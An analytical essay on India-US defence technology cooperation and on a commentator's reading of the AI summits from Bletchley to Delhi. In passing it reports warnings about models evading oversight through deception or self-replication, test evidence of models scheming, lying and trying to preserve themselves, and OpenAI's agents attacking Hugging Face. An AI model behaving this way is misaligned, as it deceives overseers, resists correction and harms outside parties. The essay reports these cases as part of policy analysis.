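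The article's clearest AI example is a partnership between the American drone maker General Atomics and the Indian company 114ai to develop AI models that process surveillance data. The article lists it among collaborations since the launch of INDUS-X but dates the announcement to February 2023, four months before the launch. The partnership therefore shows that the companies were interested in working together, but it isn't evidence that INDUS-X brought them together.

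Their argument for what India can offer centers on software. Weapons increasingly depend on it, and the United States wants more uncrewed systems to counter China's larger industrial base. By their figures, India has the world's third-largest start-up ecosystem and a fifth of the world's chip designers. This makes it a plausible partner, but the Pentagon may still not share the data and specifications that military software requires. Similar restrictions had already held back the 2012 scheme.

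Kumar and Bharadwaj wanted three or four joint challenges a year instead of two, and a five-year roadmap of subjects so that companies could raise money and hire people in time. Their most important request was about procurement. They suggested that each country make arrangements to accept technology from the other's start-ups, because a start-up could win a challenge without knowing whether either government would buy the result, or which rules would apply if an Indian and an American winner worked together. They warned that without such changes the challenges would be "merely coordinated announcements".

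Kumar's complaint about procurement is a sharp criticism in an otherwise very favourable article. He is a former defence secretary, and his old ministry runs the Indian side of the scheme, so his praise needs some caution and the complaint is more credible.

They also proposed that India and the United States develop norms for responsible military AI under INDUS-X, with companies from both countries involved. They thought more reliable products would be easier to export. Two months later, Bhatt and Bharadwaj warned that parallel processes could fragment the rules on LAWS. The two positions are compatible if the bilateral norms cover engineering and testing and leave the GGE to decide which weapons are lawful, though Bharadwaj does not make this distinction himself.

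In a joint statement of February 2025, Donald Trump and Narendra Modi launched TRUST, a technology initiative that in effect succeeded iCET. They also announced INDUS Innovation, which applies the INDUS-X model to fields such as space and energy, and agreed to open talks on a reciprocal defence procurement agreement. In October 2025 India and the United States signed a new ten-year defence framework.

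Kumar and Bharadwaj had asked for a renewed framework and reciprocal arrangements for buying technology, so official policy has moved toward their proposals. On procurement, however, the two governments have only agreed to negotiate, so the winner of a joint challenge still does not know whether either will buy its product.

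## The 2026 Delhi summit and his proposals for the next one

In April 2026, about ten weeks after the Delhi summit, Bharadwaj returned to civilian AI in an essay for the collection by Singh and colleagues. He argues that a discussion that began with "a real sense of existential threats" has "gradually matured" into one about making AI trustworthy, secure and reliable. The essay also makes proposals for the 2027 summit in Switzerland.

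The word "matured" suggests that governments talk less about extreme risks because they now understand AI better. They may instead be doing so for political reasons, and most of the essay's evidence fits either explanation.

### Counting the word "safety"

His clearest evidence is a table of how often each summit's declaration refers to "AI safety". It lists 15 references for Bletchley, 14 for Seoul, six for Paris and none for Delhi. These figures mostly match the published texts, which are *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

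| Summit | "Safe" or "safety": his count | In the text | Endorsements: his count | In the published list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 12 | 9 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 6 | 57 states in the prose; 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission in the table | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
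| Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 87 countries, the EU and the same fund |

Bharadwaj evidently counted "safe" as well as "safety", since the phrase "AI safety" appears only four times in the Bletchley text. His count for Seoul reaches 14 only if it includes the declaration's title and the word "safeguards". His table also gives the number of countries for Seoul as nine but names ten.

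These slips don't change the direction of the trend, but the counts don't show a gradual change. The Seoul declaration is much shorter than the Bletchley one, so it uses the words more often for its length. Their use fell nine months later, in Paris.

Singh and Cuéllar (2026) give a political reason for it in *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits. He thinks other countries had come to see Europeans mainly as regulators, and that the French hosts wanted to present Europe as closer to the frontier and interested in the benefits of AI.

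The discussion was also broader from the start than the essay suggests. The Bletchley Declaration never uses the word "existential". It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it also covers fairness, privacy, bias and support for developing countries. Much of what was emphasised in Delhi was already present in 2023, and the main change since then is that the warnings about extreme harm have gone.

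The essay's most important omission is India's support for the ministerial statement at Seoul. The essay's table lists India among the "notable omissions" at that summit, but India was missing only from the leaders' declaration. The next day, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in the ministerial statement, which Mohanty and Bharadwaj had cited in 2024. According to the statement, AI models could pose severe risks if they can "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or replicating themselves without permission. This warning about loss of control is more specific than any in the Bletchley text. India endorsed it less than two years before hosting the Delhi summit, whose declaration doesn't mention loss of control, so Delhi was a larger departure for India than the table implies.

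### The British and American institutes

Bharadwaj also cites changes to the first AI safety institutes as evidence. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he describes as more favourable to innovation and focused above all on national security. He concludes that the institutes have broadened their scope from concerns about bias and freedom of speech to national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

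The word "broadened" doesn't fit the history. The Bletchley Declaration had already named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and the Seoul ministers added chemical weapons. The institutes have kept this part of the original agenda and moved away from some of the rest.

This also makes the word counts a weaker guide to policy, because a government can stop saying "safety" and still test models for dangerous capabilities. Cuéllar says the American institute survived its renaming and still has a great deal of expertise in testing frontier AI. His account should reassure critics who feared that Washington would dismantle the institute, but it is less helpful to Bharadwaj's argument because it suggests that governments have continued to work on severe risks under another name.

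He counts the EU's proposals of November 2025 as part of the same shift. They would reduce bureaucracy, but they would also give the EU's AI Office central oversight of AI systems, so they are not clear evidence that governments have moved on from safety.

### What the Delhi endorsements show

Bharadwaj considers the Delhi Declaration a diplomatic success for India. China, Russia and all the G7 countries endorsed it, including the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. He thinks this shows that India balanced "divergent approaches to AI worldwide" and that governments see public trust as central to benefiting from AI.

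His total of 92 countries is uncertain. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. In the same collection, Nidhi Singh gives 92 as the total for countries and organisations together. More governments may have signed after the summit, or Bharadwaj may have counted organisations as countries. The difference barely affects his argument, because the four powers that matter most to it are all on the published list.

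The declaration they signed uses the word "voluntary" ten times and mostly "takes note" of initiatives without committing anyone to them. Its passage on security says that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, and recognises the value of industry-led measures, technical solutions and suitable policies. Bharadwaj writes that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security, but the Bletchley and Seoul texts said more about security.

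Britain signed the Delhi text after staying out of the Paris statement. By Bharadwaj's account, it stayed out because the Paris statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The Delhi text is vaguer on both, and it does not even mention the UN's planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the Paris statement supported. Britain therefore can't have signed because India had dealt with its objections. It may have signed because the text required so little, or because Washington was signing too.

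The American signature is easier to explain, since the declaration creates none of the global governance that Washington opposes.

Support was also much lower for the summit's more specific documents. Twenty-two countries endorsed a guidance note on AI governance, and twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed a charter on access to AI resources. The comparison is rough because these texts came from working groups and may not have gone to every delegation. But Balaraman Ravindran, whose group wrote the guidance note, told Singh that almost none of its supporters would have endorsed a prescriptive version (Singh and Ravindran).

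The wide endorsement is therefore better evidence that the text was thin than that countries agreed about AI. It was still an achievement, because France had failed to get the United States and Britain to sign a non-binding statement a year earlier. India correctly judged what those two countries would accept alongside China and Russia.

India seems to have settled the wording before the leaders arrived. A revised draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), is almost identical to the final version, and both omit the word "safety". Bharadwaj says India did not push for the word, but he doesn't say whether any other government objected to it. Knowing that would help show whether India preferred the omission or accepted it to gain wider support.

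### Speaking for the Global South

Singh makes a stronger claim than Bharadwaj, arguing that a country from the Global South set the terms of a major technology negotiation and won broad support for them. The published list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Ethiopia and Bangladesh. It does not include Nigeria or South Africa, which had both endorsed the Paris statement, though either may have joined later.

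India put access to computing power, data and skills at the centre of the agenda, which many developing countries had good reason to want, but delivering it will be harder. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* points to poor infrastructure, weak connectivity and regulatory barriers that make private investment less attractive. It adds that cheap Chinese technology leads some partners to overlook concerns about security and privacy. The declaration provides no money to change those incentives.

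### The company commitments and the AI Safety Commons

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Bharadwaj sees both promises as ways to make AI useful in more places.

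The second promise also affects safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Neither promise covers dangerous capabilities, whereas the commitments sixteen companies made at Seoul dealt with risk thresholds and testing before release. Ravindran said two companies declined to sign even the Delhi commitments, which the organisers had kept "lightweight". He still values the usage data, because a government can't plan for job losses without knowing which occupations are adopting AI.

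Bharadwaj argues that India remains committed to AI safety, although the summit's declaration does not mention it. His main evidence is the proposed AI Safety Commons, which would be a shared store of tools for testing, evaluating and deploying AI in the Global South.

The declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary platform for benchmarks, tools and best practices. This appears to be India's main safety project under a new name, which the February draft already used. The word "safety" has therefore disappeared from the project's name as well as from the declaration.

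The change of name would matter little if the project had enough money, but in June 2026 Ravindran said that it had not received enough funding for development work. It would begin as a repository in India that collects other people's tools and makes them easier to find. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA supported the idea, and the OECD had agreed to promote the material. His team was gathering resources, but the platform had not yet launched.

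Such a repository could help a health ministry that wants to test a chatbot in a local language but doesn't know which benchmarks exist. It can't create missing benchmarks, though Ravindran hopes its use will reveal the gaps and attract money to fill them. For now, the Commons supports Bharadwaj's claim that India remained interested in safety, but it is weak evidence that governments were ready to fund safety work.

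### Whether the wider agenda diluted safety

Singh says Western media coverage in particular portrayed the Delhi summit as a retreat from frontier risks. A month before the summit opened, the AI Now Institute warned that the official themes "can appear unfocused" and that civil society groups would not take part on equal terms.

Ravindran rejects the charge of retreat. He estimates that more than 60 percent of the summit's events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. This figure is weak evidence of attention to safety, since an event on access to computing power would count towards it.

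His better argument is that AI could improve basic health care and education for hundreds of millions of people in the Global South, so it would have been wrong to open with a tiny probability of extinction. That is a reasonable case for putting development first, but it doesn't explain why the declaration could not also include a sentence on loss of control, as the Seoul ministerial statement did.

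Cuéllar defends the wider agenda too. He doubts a global conversation about risk is possible without also taking seriously what people in different countries hope to gain from AI. But when Singh asked which risk people take too lightly, Cuéllar chose loss of control. He cited evidence of models scheming, lying and, in controlled tests, trying to preserve themselves. He also said there was still no assurance that developers test every potentially dangerous model before release. He does not want to slow AI development.

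As head of the organisation that employs Bharadwaj and Singh, Cuéllar was not an outside critic. The word "matured" covers two changes: the summits added development to their agenda, and their declarations stopped discussing loss of control. Cuéllar's answer is useful because it separates them. He supports the first change, and his answer gives a reason to regret the second.

### Norms for security and trustworthiness

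Bharadwaj's first proposal is that Switzerland should work out what AI security and trustworthiness mean for everyone. It should then develop norms from those principles and see whether countries can build the capacity to comply. He thinks Switzerland's neutrality and experience of hosting international organisations make it a suitable place to start.

The proposal addresses a weakness of the Delhi text, which uses "secure", "trustworthy" and "robust" without defining them. Governments already use the words differently. The British and American institutes associate security with national security, while Ravindran counts job displacement as a safety issue. He describes trust as broader than safety, because AI should be safe and people should also see it as safe. But people can trust an unsafe system, so a norm on trustworthiness would need an independent measure of safety.

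The Seoul ministerial statement would be a natural first draft for Switzerland to work from. Its principles for safety and security include transparency, explainability, privacy, accountability and meaningful human oversight. Switzerland, India, Britain and the United States all joined the statement, although China and Russia did not. Unfortunately, Bharadwaj's essay doesn't mention it.

However, clear definitions would probably reduce support. India obtained its long list of signatures with undefined terms, and Switzerland may have to choose between a similarly long list and norms with specific content.

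### A CERN-like body for audits

Bharadwaj's second, more original proposal is for Switzerland to open discussions on an institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to audit AI models independently. Testing is expensive, and large technology companies and state-backed institutes do most of it. A shared body would give developing countries and start-ups access to evaluation tools. Its audits would also be "contextual", which presumably means they would reflect local languages and conditions.

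CERN is a good example of how to share costs, since its members jointly pay for equipment that few of them could afford alone. It is less helpful as a guide to access, because CERN's physicists experiment with their own machines, whereas an auditor needs to examine AI models that belong to someone else.

How much this matters depends on the audit. Anyone can test an open-weight model, which its developer has released for others to download and run. A shared body could also test many commercial products through ordinary paid access, for example to tell a ministry whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice in Swahili. Testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities would require the company's cooperation and perhaps its government's. Ravindran expects governments to control much of the access to the most capable models, and says that only two countries have such models.

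The proposal is therefore most practical for the everyday failures that concern users in the Global South, and would do less about loss of control. For the Geneva summit, Cuéllar hopes countries will share methods for assessing scheming and loss of control, which would cover some of that gap. He also mentions a "CERN for AI", an idea he attributes to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. That body would study how AI works, while Bharadwaj's would mainly be a service for countries and companies that can't test models themselves.

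Bharadwaj doesn't say who would pay, who could request an audit or what would happen after a bad result. He also doesn't explain how the new body would relate to the international network of AI safety institutes, which already develops common testing methods. The Commons' shortage of money is a discouraging sign for the proposal, since a repository costs far less than a laboratory.

### The limits he identifies himself

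Before making these proposals, Bharadwaj concedes that governments, especially those leading in AI, have little interest in a global AI watchdog similar to the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. He cites the American statement in Delhi as a sign of this reluctance.

His proposals are modest enough to withstand that objection, because the norms would be voluntary and countries could choose whether to use the audit service. Willing governments could set up the service without the United States, but it would then have less chance of examining unreleased American models.

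In his more ambitious conclusion, Bharadwaj says the next task is to "negotiate and test an international mechanism" capable of addressing the risks. If this means more than shared norms and optional audits, it would face the American opposition he has just described, and he doesn't explain how to overcome it.

### Events since April 2026

Events in the months after the essay weakened the idea that the discussion had matured beyond extreme risks. By June, Singh was asking Ravindran about models that could find software vulnerabilities and exploit them in several steps without human help. He said people had not expected this. He predicted short-term disruption, followed by a new balance in which developers routinely use AI to check their code. India would have to rely on foreign models for that defence, because its own developers had concentrated on other uses.

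OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face. Bharadwaj's preferred terms cover part of this, since a break-in is a security problem. But when a company's own agents carry out the attack, the company has also failed to control them. The Delhi Declaration has no paragraph on that danger, though the Seoul ministers' statement did.

His point about political appetite has held up better, although Washington is willing to discuss AI safety with Beijing, its main rival, while opposing global governance. The two have agreed on a channel for these discussions, but it leaves out India and nearly all the other governments that endorsed the Delhi text.

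The UN offers wider participation but has moved slowly. Bharadwaj's essay cites an April 2026 note in which the UN was still drafting the themes and structure of its Global Dialogue.

Ravindran wants the Geneva summit to keep the focus on the Global South and to commit more resources to carrying out its agreements. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, by contrast, stressed national capabilities and trusted partnerships at the Global Technology Summit in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). Starting with a small group of trusted partners might be the easiest way to set up a shared audit body, but the body would serve Bharadwaj's purpose only if countries outside the group could use it too.
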